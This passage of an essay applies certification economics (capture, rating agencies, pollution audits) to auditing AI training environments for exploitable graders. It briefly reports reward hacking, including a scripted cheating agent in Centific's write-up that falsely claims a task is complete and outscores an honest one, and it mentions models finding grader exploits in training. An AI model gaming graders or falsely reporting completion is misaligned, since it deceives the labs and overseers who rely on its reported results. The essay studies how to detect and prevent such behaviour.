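A certifier may also prefer a more precise test than the one that would best inform buyers. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024), sellers do not know their own quality at first, and buyers cannot tell an untested seller from one that hid a bad result. The certifier profits most from the test sellers would pay most for, which is precise and expensive. Only some sellers buy it, and those with bad results hide them and sell alongside the untested. A regulator that wanted buyers to know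 as much as possible would choose a coarser test that groups the worst results together. The certifier would then set a fee at which every seller buys the test, and all would disclose their results.

Asseyer and Weksler point out that credit ratings, which have around twenty grades, cover only about half of American municipal bonds, while the much coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. The comparison fits their theory but is weak evidence for it, since bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways. For environments, the danger is that a certifier sells deep audits to a few leading vendors while most tasks go unexamined. A public register of every audit begun, whatever its outcome, would stop vendors from passing off failed environments as untested, though it might also deter some from applying.

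### Signalling and inspection

So far the vendor has ordered the audit, but a lab could order it instead. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, compared the two arrangements, keeping the certifier, test and product the same. They found that a seller uses certification as a signal that its product is good, while a buyer uses it as an inspection to check whether a high price is justified.

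The difference is clearest when nobody orders an audit. If vendors normally order audits, labs can infer that a vendor without a certificate has something to hide. If labs order them, a lab learns nothing about a task from the lack of an audit, because the lab itself chose not to order one.

Suppose half of all tasks are good. Good tasks are worth $2,000 to a lab and cost $1,200 to make, while the rest are worth $200 and cost nothing to make. A lab that could not tell them apart would pay at most the average value, $1,100, so vendors of good tasks would leave the market.

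If the vendor commissions certification, a monopoly certifier charges $800, the whole difference between a good task's value and its cost. Vendors of good tasks pay this and sell at $2,000. Vendors of bad tasks don't apply and sell at $200, so labs always know which kind they are buying.

If the lab commissions audits, the vendor names a price and the lab then decides whether to order one. If the lab always ordered an audit, no vendor would ask a high price for a bad task, and the audits would waste money. If it never did, every vendor would ask a high price. In the only stable outcome, both sides act partly at random. Vendors ask $1,200 for all good tasks and 80% of bad ones. The lab audits five sixths of the tasks offered at that price and rejects the bad ones it finds.

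| | Vendor commissions | Lab commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier's fee | $800 | $444 |
| Price of a good task | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| Share of all tasks audited | 50% | 75% |
| Share of bad tasks sold at the good price | 0% | 13% |
| Share of bad tasks left unsold | 0% | 67% |
| Certifier's revenue per task on the market | $400 | $333 |

Lab-commissioned certification takes more audits and still lets some bad tasks through. It also gives the certifier a perverse incentive to keep the lab unsure, because a lab will pay most for an inspection when it is most unsure. The certifier would like to charge $450, which would leave the lab judging a high-priced task equally likely to be good or bad. In this example it can charge only $444, because at $450 the price of a good task would fall below the $1,200 it costs to make.

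These results still hold if a vendor capable of good work can choose to do bad work instead. The fee for vendor-commissioned certification then drops from $800 to $600, because the certifier has to leave that vendor at least the $200 it could earn from a bad task.

These figures overstate the advantage of vendor-commissioned certification for environments. Much of the loss under lab-commissioned certification comes from bad tasks that go unsold although they are worth $200. An exploitable task may be worth nothing to a lab, or do harm, so leaving it unsold is no loss. Bad tasks also sell at the good price less often as their value falls, because the lab has to inspect more often to deter a vendor that has little to lose. If a bad task were worth $20 instead of $200, only about 1% of bad tasks would sell at the good price. Vendor-commissioned certification would still need fewer audits, but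 it would be only slightly better at keeping bad tasks out of training.

Stahl and Strausz found an exception when a subsidy lets the certifier charge buyers well below cost. Buyer-commissioned certification can then be better for society as a whole, because occasional checks may deter cheating with fewer audits. They use this result to explain consumer organisations such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest, which receives public money and sells its test results to consumers. It once ordered products directly from their makers, but switched to buying them in shops after finding that makers had manipulated the samples. The fingerprint on an environment's certificate would guard against the same kind of manipulation.

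### How car makers buy parts

In Stahl and Strausz's model, seller-commissioned certification makes the market more transparent even with only one seller and one buyer, although one might expect a few powerful buyers to order audits themselves. They based this set-up on the car industry, which resembles the market for environments in some ways.

An earlier version of their paper, *Certification and Exchange in Vertically Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2009), describes the case in more detail. It draws on a survey of all German car makers and 13 important suppliers. Most parts are specific to one car model, and a single supplier usually makes each complex part, so there is one seller and one buyer. When the car maker decides to buy, it does not know how good the part will be.

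EDAG, a German engineering company, tests such parts for all the major car makers. It examines a prototype or a part from the trial series made just before full production and checks, among other things, whether it meets safety standards. It had six or seven competitors worldwide at the time, but dominated testing for some components. In about 80% of cases the supplier requests the test, and the car maker's decision to buy depends on the result.

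An environment built for one lab and sold only to that lab is much like a part built for one car model. In both markets, a small supplier has to convince a large customer before the customer commits to an expensive production line or training run. The car-parts case shows that large buyers can rely on tests that their suppliers order.

It is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation, because a supplier may order the test to meet the car maker's expectations rather than to signal quality. This may not matter much for labs, since a lab could require a certificate in its contracts and get the same result.

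Car parts are easier to certify than training environments for two reasons. A certifier that passes a bad part is likely to be found out once the cars are on the road, and then faces legal liability and damage to its reputation, but a lab may never notice an exploit that its model learned, or may be unable to trace it to a particular environment. Car parts also face roughly the same stresses from year to year, while an environment has to withstand stronger models every few months.

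### What vendors know about their own exploits

Both Lizzeri's result and the signalling argument depend on vendors knowing more than labs do. *How to Sell Hard Information* points out that Lizzeri's certifier would otherwise earn nothing. A vendor that knew no more than the labs could refuse the test, and labs would learn nothing from seeing the refusal. In the first example, its task would still sell for $1,000.

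A certifier can still earn money from uninformed vendors if labs cannot see who has ordered a test. Suppose a task is equally likely to be worth $2,000 or nothing, and neither side knows which. If labs expect no test, the task sells for $1,000. A vendor that secretly orders a test can show a good result and sell at $2,000, or hide a bad one and still get $1,000. That averages $1,500, so the vendor will pay any fee below $500. But once labs expect vendors to test, they treat a missing result as a bad one and pay nothing. Every vendor then has to buy the test, and after a fee of about $500 it earns about $500 on average instead of $1,000.

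Real vendors are somewhere in between, since they at least know how hard they looked for exploits. If the certifier publishes its attack budget, a vendor can also run the audit beforehand with the same model for a few dollars or less per task. Vendors would then have a fair idea of whether they would pass, and labs could reasonably be suspicious of one that never applied. But neither side knows what a stronger model would find, so labs can't infer anything about that from a missing certificate.

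*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) studies sellers with this kind of partial knowledge. It distinguishes revealing what the seller already knows from producing new evidence by testing. In the model, a monopoly certifier reveals all of the seller's knowledge but supplies too little new evidence, even though testing costs it nothing.

A certifier can reveal what sellers know without testing anything. It can offer the same certificate at many prices and let buyers see which price each seller paid. More confident sellers choose more expensive certificates. Each certificate costs exactly as much as the resulting reputation earns the seller, so no seller gains by misrepresenting what it knows. To make honesty strictly better than pretending, the certifier would have to add a very small amount of testing and adjust the prices to match.

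Adding a real test to the cheap certificate, which is meant for less confident sellers, is less profitable for the certifier. A seller that is probably good benefits more from a test than one that is probably bad, so confident sellers would want the cheap certificate. The certifier would then have to charge them less for the expensive certificate to keep them from switching.

In Celik and Strausz's main example, a seller's chance of being good is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller decides how much to offer after the certificate is public. The total value of trade is 1/4 if the buyer learns nothing, 1/3 if the buyer learns what the seller knows, and 1/2 if the buyer learns the true quality. The certifier reveals only what the seller knows and runs no informative test. This extreme outcome depends on the example. When information is more valuable, the certifier tests every seller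 to some degree and fully tests the best ones. In one such case, only sellers with at least a 75% chance of being good get a full test.

This result is worrying for environments because the certifier holds back the evidence labs need most. A lab can already learn something about a vendor's confidence by asking for a guarantee, but the vendor cannot tell it about exploits the vendor has never found. Labs should therefore specify the attack budget themselves rather than let a monopoly certifier choose how much testing to sell.

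### Honest results and several kinds of quality

All these models assume that the certifier reports truthfully. Stahl and Strausz say that they leave bribery and manipulation aside, and that their case for seller-commissioned certification could be overturned if having sellers commission it made those problems much worse. An honest certifier can also make mistakes, as happened with the approvals of the PIN terminals. If bad environments sometimes pass, their vendors will apply too, and a certificate will separate good vendors from bad ones less reliably.

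In these models, all buyers also agree on what counts as quality. That is nearly true of some properties of an environment. Every lab wants graders that accept honest solutions and that a publicly available model can't easily cheat. But a task that is too easy for one lab's model may suit another's, and exploit rates depend on which model is attacking. Stahl and Strausz limit their conclusions to quality that all buyers rank the same way, and note that buyers often hire their own advisers to judge fit.

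Where quality has several parts, a certifier could sell a separate report on each. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) analyses this for a seller that starts out uninformed and can choose which reports to buy and show. Its example is a plot of land that might have sinkholes or soft soil, each with probability 1/2. A family house needs only one of the two to be favourable. Selling two reports then raises the certifier's guaranteed revenue from 3/16 to 1/4 of the value of good land. A taller building needs both to be favourable, and splitting the report gains the certifier nothing. If a seller shows only one good report, buyers suspect that it is hiding a bad one on the other question.

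A training task's grader has to reject cheats and accept honest solutions, so the certifier should sell the results of both tests together and publish both. Vendors could commission that part of the audit, since every lab can use it. It is better for each lab to test how hard a task is for a particular model and how well the grader resists cheating by the lab's own unreleased model.

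## Vendor-paid certification and capture

A vendor with a batch of exploitable tasks would gain a lot from a false certificate. If the vendor also pays for the audit, the certifier may favour it in return for bribes or repeat business, which economists call capture. *Who Should Pay for Certification?* (Stahl and Strausz, 2010) argues that sellers should commission certification, but assumes an honest certifier. Rating agencies and pollution auditors are also paid by the firms they assess, and researchers have measured how much this distorts their assessments.

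### What keeps a certifier honest

A certifier that sells a false certificate collects a bribe now but risks the trust that all its later fees depend on. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) worked out when that risk is enough to keep the certifier honest.

Suppose again that tasks are worth between $0 and $2,000 to a lab, spread evenly over that range, and that one vendor offers one task each period. The certifier measures each task's worth at no cost and publishes it exactly, for a fee of $500. Vendors of tasks worth more than $1,000 buy the certificate. The others sell their tasks uncertified for $500, the average worth of those tasks. The certifier therefore earns $250 per period on average.

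The vendor of a worthless task also gets $500 without a certificate. With a certificate falsely rating the task as top quality, the vendor could sell it for $2,000, so it would pay a bribe of up to $1,500. In Strausz's model, buyers discover the lie once they use the product and never trust the certifier again. So the certifier will refuse the bribe only if its future profits are worth at least $1,500 today, which is six times its average profit per period.

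The discount factor δ is what a dollar earned one period from now is worth today. A profit of π in every future period is therefore worth δπ + δ²π + …, or δπ/(1 − δ). In the example, the certifier stays honest if δ is at least 0.857.

A certifier that charges very little has little to lose by taking bribes. If δ is 0.9, the certifier in the example stays honest only at fees between about $262 and $850. Above that range, too few vendors buy the certificate. Labs would have reason to distrust a certifier that charged $100, so competition cannot safely push the fee down to the cost of an audit. Strausz found cases in which the certifier has to charge more than the most profitable fee to stay honest. A higher fee leaves some better tasks uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified tasks and so lowers the bribe that vendors will pay.

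Competition also divides the future profits. If two certifiers share the market at a fee of $500, each earns an average of $125 per period but can still collect a whole bribe, so to stay honest it needs future profits worth twelve periods' earnings instead of six. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, because price competition drives the fee down to the lowest level that keeps a certifier honest, and at that fee only a certifier with the whole market has enough future profit at stake to refuse bribes.

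The same reasoning explains why buyers might trust a certifier more than they trust vendors. Suppose 35 vendors take turns selling, and each tries to build its own reputation for describing its tasks truthfully. A vendor's next sale is 35 periods away, so honesty is profitable only if δ is at least 0.988. For a certifier that serves all 35 and charges the fee that best protects its honesty, δ needs to be only 0.854.

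Strausz assumes that buyers always detect a false certificate. The following condition is not his. It simplifies his model and adds a chance of detection *q*, the probability that a false certificate comes to light and ruins the certifier:

bribe ≤ *q* × δπ/(1 − δ).

If π, the certifier's yearly profit, is $1 million and δ, the yearly discount factor, is 0.9, future profits are worth $9 million. The risk of losing them deters the certifier from taking bribes of up to $9 million if detection is certain, but only up to $450,000 if the chance of detection is 5%. A vendor about to lose a six- or seven-figure contract might well offer more than $450,000.

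### Why a false certificate might never come to light

For a false certificate to ruin the certifier, the model in training has to find the exploit, and the lab has to notice it and trace it to a particular environment. Someone then has to show that the certifier should have caught it. If each of these four steps happens half the time, *q* is about 6%. It may be lower still, because the lab also has to tell other buyers and has little reason to warn its rivals.

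A certifier's fault is especially hard to prove. When a certified environment fails, a lab cannot easily tell whether the certifier took a bribe, did careless work or simply tested it with a weaker attacker.

A delay in exposure weakens the deterrent less than a low chance of exposure does. If a false certificate is certain to be exposed, but three years later, the deterrent falls from $9 million to about $6.6 million. However, the certifier can sell more false certificates during those years, and it can lose its reputation only once. If it sells ten, each with a 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 40%. The expected loss is then about $3.6 million, or $361,000 per certificate, compared with $450,000 for a single false certificate.

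Strausz notes that documented cases of capture are fairly rare, and that the accounting firm Andersen collapsed after it falsely certified Enron's accounts. This suggests that the risk to their reputation often keeps certifiers honest. But documented cases would also be rare if most false certificates went unnoticed.

Capture does not require anyone to hand over money. A vendor can simply threaten to take its business elsewhere. Suppose it provides a share *s* of the certifier's profits. If the certifier fails the vendor's tasks and the vendor leaves, the certifier keeps a share 1 − *s* of its future profits. If it passes them, it keeps everything with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise loses everything. Honesty therefore pays only if

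*s* ≤ *q*.

With a 5% chance of detection, no vendor can safely provide more than 5% of the certifier's profits, so the certifier needs at least 20 clients of equal size. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups that make environments, but a certifier would probably not win all of them as clients, and its clients would differ in size. One of the big data companies could provide far more than 5% of the certifier's income.

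### Coarser grades as a protection

A certifier can also reduce the temptation to cheat by making its best certificate less valuable to a dishonest vendor. Pollrich and Wagner proved that coarser grades can keep a certifier honest when full disclosure would not. In the earlier example based on their model, the certifier earns an average of $500 per task whether it reveals every result or charges a flat $500 fee and gives some good tasks the same B grade as the bad ones.

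Under full disclosure, the vendor of a bad task would pay up to $2,000, the price of a good task, for a false certificate. The certifier refuses if its future profits are worth at least four periods' profit, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.8. With two grades, the vendor can already sell the bad task for $500 with a B, which just covers the fee. It would still pay up to $2,000 for a false A, but the certifier would give up the ordinary $500 fee and so gain only $1,500. The certifier then refuses if its future profits are worth at least three periods' profit, which lowers the minimum δ to 0.75.

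Pollrich and Wagner warn that banning imprecise grades could cause certification to fail altogether where certifiers have little future profit to lose. For environments, though, the benefit of imprecise grades seems too small to justify their drawbacks. They cut the future profit needed to prevent capture by a quarter, while raising the chance of detection from 5% to 20% would cut it by three quarters. Imprecise grades also give bad tasks, which labs most need to avoid, the same grade as a third of the good ones.

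### What happened when rating agencies began charging issuers

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to default. They once sold their ratings to investors, but the large agencies now charge the issuers of the bonds they rate, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Moody's made this change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to measure the effect of the change.

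"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general change in the economy or in bond quality would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it cannot easily explain why S&P's caught up.

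S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of one rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved it $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The comparison alone doesn't show which agency had been more accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before. But its ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, and a general correction would have raised the ratings of other bonds too.

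The change was modest, and ratings still had value. However, corporate bonds encourage honest ratings because everyone can see a default. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) examines the complex mortgage products whose ratings collapsed in 2007 and 2008. An analyst at a large agency had written in an email that a product "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

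A few customers dominated that market. In one official sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for issuers that return often or have larger products to rate. They cite evidence that agencies rated large issuers of structured products more favourably. A certifier of environments would have similarly few customers.

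The agencies also had room for judgment. Griffin and Tang (2009), cited by Bolton and colleagues, found that agencies often adjusted the output of their own risk models before setting a rating, and that these adjustments tended to be upward. An auditor of environments has even more room, because it has to decide which rewarded attempts count as wrong, as the conflicting audits of DeepSWE showed. A captured certifier could choose the standard of proof that gives the lower figure for wrongly rewarded attempts without stating anything false. The certificate's definition of an exploit should therefore be set before the audit and be the same for every vendor.

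### Shopping among honest certifiers

Results can be biased even if every certifier is honest. A bond issuer usually pays a credit rating agency only if the issuer decides to publish the rating, so it can ask several agencies and publish the most favorable rating. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) in which agencies report truthfully but the issuers' choice still misleads naive investors. Noisier ratings make this worse because they vary more, which gives the issuer a better chance of getting a flattering one.

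The same thing could happen with environments. Suppose a certificate requires exploits on at most 5% of 300 sampled tasks, and an environment's true exploit rate is 6%. The environment would pass an honest audit by chance about a quarter of the time. A vendor that could order three independent audits and hide the failures would get a certificate roughly 60% of the time.

Bolton and colleagues found that two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance to shop for a favorable rating. They also cite a study by Becker and Milbourn (2009), in which the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as Fitch became a stronger competitor. Other causes may have contributed, since the study compared periods and industries and did not assign competition at random.

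The model relies heavily on investors who take ratings at face value. Labs are probably harder to fool, because they can test an environment themselves and bear the loss if it is bad. But a lab that repeats every audit gains nothing from certification, and as labs rely more on certificates to save work, they become more like the trusting investors in the model.

### When buyers pay the certifier

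If buyers pay the certifier, sellers lose their direct hold over it. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Together with S&P's change in 1974, this is fairly good evidence that charging sellers raises ratings.

However, buyers also have interests in the rating. An investor who already owns a bond benefits from a high rating, while one who has bet against it benefits from a low one. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it did not know which positions its clients held. In some cases the agency's founder, who was also its main analyst, had received this information.

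Tang, Peytcheva and Li describe an experiment on this conflict in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Graduate business students acted as rating analysts and received the output of a standard rating model. They gave higher ratings when an important client owned the company's securities and lower ones when the client had bet against them. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were more sophisticated. The experiment shows that such a bias is possible but doesn't establish how large it is in practice, because students without careers at stake may behave differently from professional analysts.

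A lab that paid the certifier might want a harsh report on a vendor before negotiating a price, or a lenient one if its own staff had invested in the vendor, as with Bespoke Labs. If several labs shared the fee, their interests would conflict, making it harder for any one of them to steer the result.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reform seller-paid audits comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Auditors needed a new licence every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, some auditors offered a report for $200 to $300, less than the measurements would have cost.

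Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the reform and left the rest under the old rules.

Under the reform, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant could not replace. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, compared with the roughly $480 plants normally paid. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

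Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reports with measurements in both groups. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Repeated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the reform | 39% | 14% |

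Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of particle readings as over the limit, but when the readings were repeated, 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reform, so the improvement did not come just from choosing better auditors.

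About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Accurate audits improved behaviour where bad results led to heavy penalties. Labs would likewise have to reject environments with bad results, or pay less for them, to give vendors a reason to repair them.

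Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Weaker evidence supports paying auditors by accuracy, since reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when those payments began. The regulator in the experiment could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. No one has comparable power over vendors of training environments, although a large lab could refuse to buy from those that won't take part.

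### Firms that build and audit

Some companies that audit environments also sell them. In *How flawed RL environments can produce misleading AI agent scores*, Mukherji, Mantravadi and colleagues explain that their company, Centific, builds environments for leading labs and audits them before delivery. For one office task, they scripted an honest agent that made 75 calls to the software's tools and a cheating agent that made none. The cheating agent wrote a paragraph claiming that the work was complete, and it received the higher score. It outscored the honest agent on 13 of 16 tasks.

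The company reports that it now scores the state of the software after each attempt, not just the agent's claims. Its openness about its own failures suggests that builders can be capable auditors, and they know the common mistakes well. Mukherji and colleagues also advise labs to demand cheating-test results with every task. However, the vendor would choose the attacks, as with any vendor's own quality control.

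In Strausz's model, each dollar a vendor spends on a bribe is worth λ dollars to the certifier, where λ is between 0 and 1. Secret or indirect payments waste some of the money, which lowers λ and makes it easier for the certifier to stay honest. When the vendor and the certifier are the same firm, λ is 1. Strausz's example is Sony Pictures, which paid a $325,000 fine after it invented favourable reviews of its own films and attributed them to a real newspaper.

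A builder that certified its competitors' environments would instead be tempted to fail them, since it could gain by doing so. It would also see their tasks and graders. A firm that makes training environments should therefore not certify any, including its own.

Certifiers that sell other services to vendors have a less obvious conflict of interest. Andersen, Enron's auditor, allegedly also earned lucrative fees from Enron for other work, and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 later restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Rating agencies remain more diversified. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and another $1.2 billion from other services.

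Strausz argues that such restrictions could backfire, because a certifier with less business has less to lose from dishonesty. The condition *s* ≤ *q* helps reconcile the two views. Selling extra services to a vendor under audit increases that vendor's share of the certifier's profits, and so increases the pressure to please it. Selling services to other customers gives the certifier more to lose from dishonesty without giving the vendor more power. For example, a certifier could safely test software for banks, but it should not sell hardening to a vendor and then certify the result, because it would be judging its own work.

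### Changing how vendors pay

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three main credit rating agencies agreed that issuers would pay a flat fee in advance, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, such fees remove the agency's reason to inflate a rating. Issuers could still shop around for the best rating, so the agencies would also have to publish every rating they produce. Bolton and colleagues add that an agency certain of its fee may put less effort into its work.

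A flat fee also doesn't remove the threat of lost business. A vendor that pays the certifier before the audit can still choose a different certifier next time if the audit is harsh.

Pollrich and Strausz showed that flat fees can also make certificates vaguer. In their model, banning fees that depend on the certification result changes neither the certifier's profit nor the market's efficiency, because the certifier adjusts what it reveals. The model leaves out dishonest certifiers, so it doesn't show that flat fees fail to prevent bribery. The finding also depends on the certifier being able to change its disclosure rule, so labs could avoid the loss of information by fixing the certificate's contents at the same time as the fee.

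Even completely separating certifiers from sellers may not make certification accurate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping for ratings inflates them but argues that removing this incentive would not by itself make them accurate. A guaranteed income removes a certifier's reason to lie but gives it no reason to search hard for exploits.

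Pooled fees and random assignment protect against capture better than flat fees because the vendor no longer chooses its certifier. The vendor cannot shop for a lenient certifier or punish a strict one by leaving, so it can only influence the certifier with a bribe. The pool also has to pay enough to cover a thorough audit. In Gujarat, low audit prices under the old rules were a sign that some auditors had skipped the measurements.

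Random assignment needs at least two certifiers, while Strausz's argument favours one. Better detection can make up for each certifier's lower earnings. If two certifiers each earn $500,000 a year and δ is 0.9, a 20% chance of detection deters bribes of up to $900,000. With a single certifier that earns $1 million a year, a 5% chance deters bribes of only up to $450,000.

Getting labs to participate is the harder problem. Gujarat's regulator could impose the system on every eligible plant, but labs would have to agree on a pool of certifiers and refuse certificates from outside it. With so few vendors, a certifier might also guess which one it would be assigned next and seek its favour. A large lab could start alone by choosing the certifier at random for the environments it buys, even if the vendor paid the fee.

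### Checking the certifier's work

Random re-checks raise the low chance of detecting a false audit. If an independent party repeats 20% of audits and exposes every false one among them, re-checks alone deter a certifier with $1 million in yearly profit from taking bribes of up to $1.8 million. Re-checks are also easier for environments than for factories, because a factory's emissions change from day to day. With an environment, the re-checker can use the fingerprint on the certificate to confirm that it has exactly the version that was audited.

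The re-check should begin with the same attacker and budget as the original audit. Suppose the certificate states that the attacker broke 4% of tasks, with an upper bound of 6.4%, and the re-checker breaks 12 of 60 fresh tasks. Even if the true rate were at that bound, a re-check would break 12 or more tasks less than once in a thousand times. At the prices in Rajan's audit, twenty attempts on each of 60 tasks would cost about $83 in model fees. Confirming the exploits would take additional time.

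A stronger attacker would find more exploits, which is useful to labs, but finding them would not prove that the certifier did anything wrong. The re-checker could confirm each new exploit by replaying it against the graders, then see whether the original attacker finds it within the original budget. The certifier probably cheated or was careless if the original attacker does find it; otherwise, the certificate was honest but is now out of date.

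The re-checker could also be captured. In the Gujarat experiment, the re-checkers were colleges that were not allowed to audit the participating plants, so they had no business to win from those plants. A re-checker of environments should likewise earn nothing from vendors or the certifier.

Publishing misses would let other labs learn of them, not just the lab that found them. If certifiers are honest, at most about one certified environment in twenty should have a true exploit rate above its stated upper bound. If later tests with the same attacker put 10 of a certifier's 40 environments above their bounds, when about two would be expected by chance, labs would have good reason to stop trusting that certifier. A public list that mixed these misses with exploits found by newer models would also hurt the reputations of honest certifiers and give them a reason to hide their mistakes.

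Published results can also reveal cheating without a re-check. Gujarat's auditors reported an implausible number of readings just under the limit. If a certificate requires an exploit rate below 5% and a certifier repeatedly reports 4.8% or 4.9%, labs should suspect cheating.

Liability would add a payment to the loss of reputation. If a false certificate costs the certifier damages *D* as well as its future profits, the condition becomes

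bribe ≤ *q* × (δπ/(1 − δ) + *D*).

Damages of $3 million raise the deterrent by only $150,000 when *q* is 5%, but by $600,000 when it is 20%, so liability can't replace detection. A lab would also struggle to prove in court that a particular environment taught its model a particular exploit, or to put a dollar value on the harm.

A deposit that the certifier forfeits after a failed re-check would avoid both questions. The contract would name the attacker, the budget and the difference in results that counts as a failure, so nobody would have to trace the damage to a trained model. The contract should exclude exploits that only a stronger attacker can find. Otherwise the certifier would have to insure itself against every future model, and it might refuse to examine the environments that most need an audit.

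## Access, secrecy and software escrow

To audit an environment, a certifier needs access to the environment, its grader and a capable attacking model. These belong to companies that often compete with one another and have good reasons to keep them secret.

### What a certifier needs

| Item | Who controls it | Why they may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The environment and its tasks | The vendor, or the lab under an exclusive sale | A copy could reach a rival and show what the lab is training its model to do. |
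| The grader's source code | The vendor | It shows how to cheat the tests and how the vendor builds them. |
| Reference solutions | The vendor | A model that has memorised them no longer has to solve the tasks. |
| An attacking model about as strong as the one in training | The lab | It is among the lab's most valuable secrets. |
| Reports of exploits found in training | The lab | They reveal faults in its models and help rivals that bought the same tasks. |

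A vendor that sells an environment exclusively to one lab may not be free to show it to anyone else, so the contract would need an exception for the certifier. The lab may be reluctant to grant one, since a leak would destroy the advantage it paid extra for.

CAISI suggests that benchmark makers supply reference solutions in a format that auditing software can read, but only on request, because solutions posted online can end up in a model's training data.

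Exploit reports are valuable because they come from the most persistent attacker, the model in training. After people discovered that models could find later fixes in SWE-bench's version history, outsiders used the benchmark's public logs to assess the effect on the leaderboard. Labs rarely publish similar records from training. But a lab could keep its rollouts private and still send the certifier a description of each exploit, with the fingerprint of the environment version in which it worked. The certifier could then replay the exploit independently.

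### The gap between public and unreleased models

The attacking model is the hardest item to obtain. Newer models can cheat on tasks that older ones cannot, and the model a lab is about to train may be stronger than any a certifier can rent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models.

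On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). If labs keep improving models they do not release, an audit by the strongest public model will become a poorer guide to what happens in training.

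Renting a model also exposes the tasks to its developer. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a person who sits an exam remembers little of it, whereas every call to a rented model sends the full question to the developer, which may log it. An audit of an environment would also expose the grader's source code if the attacking model is allowed to read the grader, because the code has to be in the prompt. The developer might be a rival that an exclusive sale was meant to shut out. It could promise not to keep the data, but neither the vendor nor the certifier could easily check.

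A certifier can avoid this leak by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run it on their own machines. However, an open-weight model is a weaker attacker than the best closed models. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which are probably closer to the skills needed to break a grader. The lag behind unreleased models must be longer.

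Open-weight models can also come with legal limits. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, warns that some licences restrict the use of a model's outputs to develop or improve a competing model. Such a licence might forbid a certifier from using the model to attack an environment if the attacks led to repairs and the environment trains another company's model.

AI labs have already let an outside organization test unreleased models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used this access to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. The project did not audit training environments.

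### How software escrow works

Software companies have long deposited secrets with a neutral party. Business customers usually receive a program they can run but not the source code they would need to repair it. Under an escrow contract, the developer deposits the source code with an agent, who releases it to the customer if the developer fails in specified ways. *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, by the lawyer Baldia, describes how the three parties usually arrange this.

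The deposit should contain everything a reasonably skilled person needs to run, maintain and modify the software independently, including source code, build scripts, specifications and third-party components. The developer also has to keep the deposit current. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* requires the first deposit within 20 business days and another copy after each new release.

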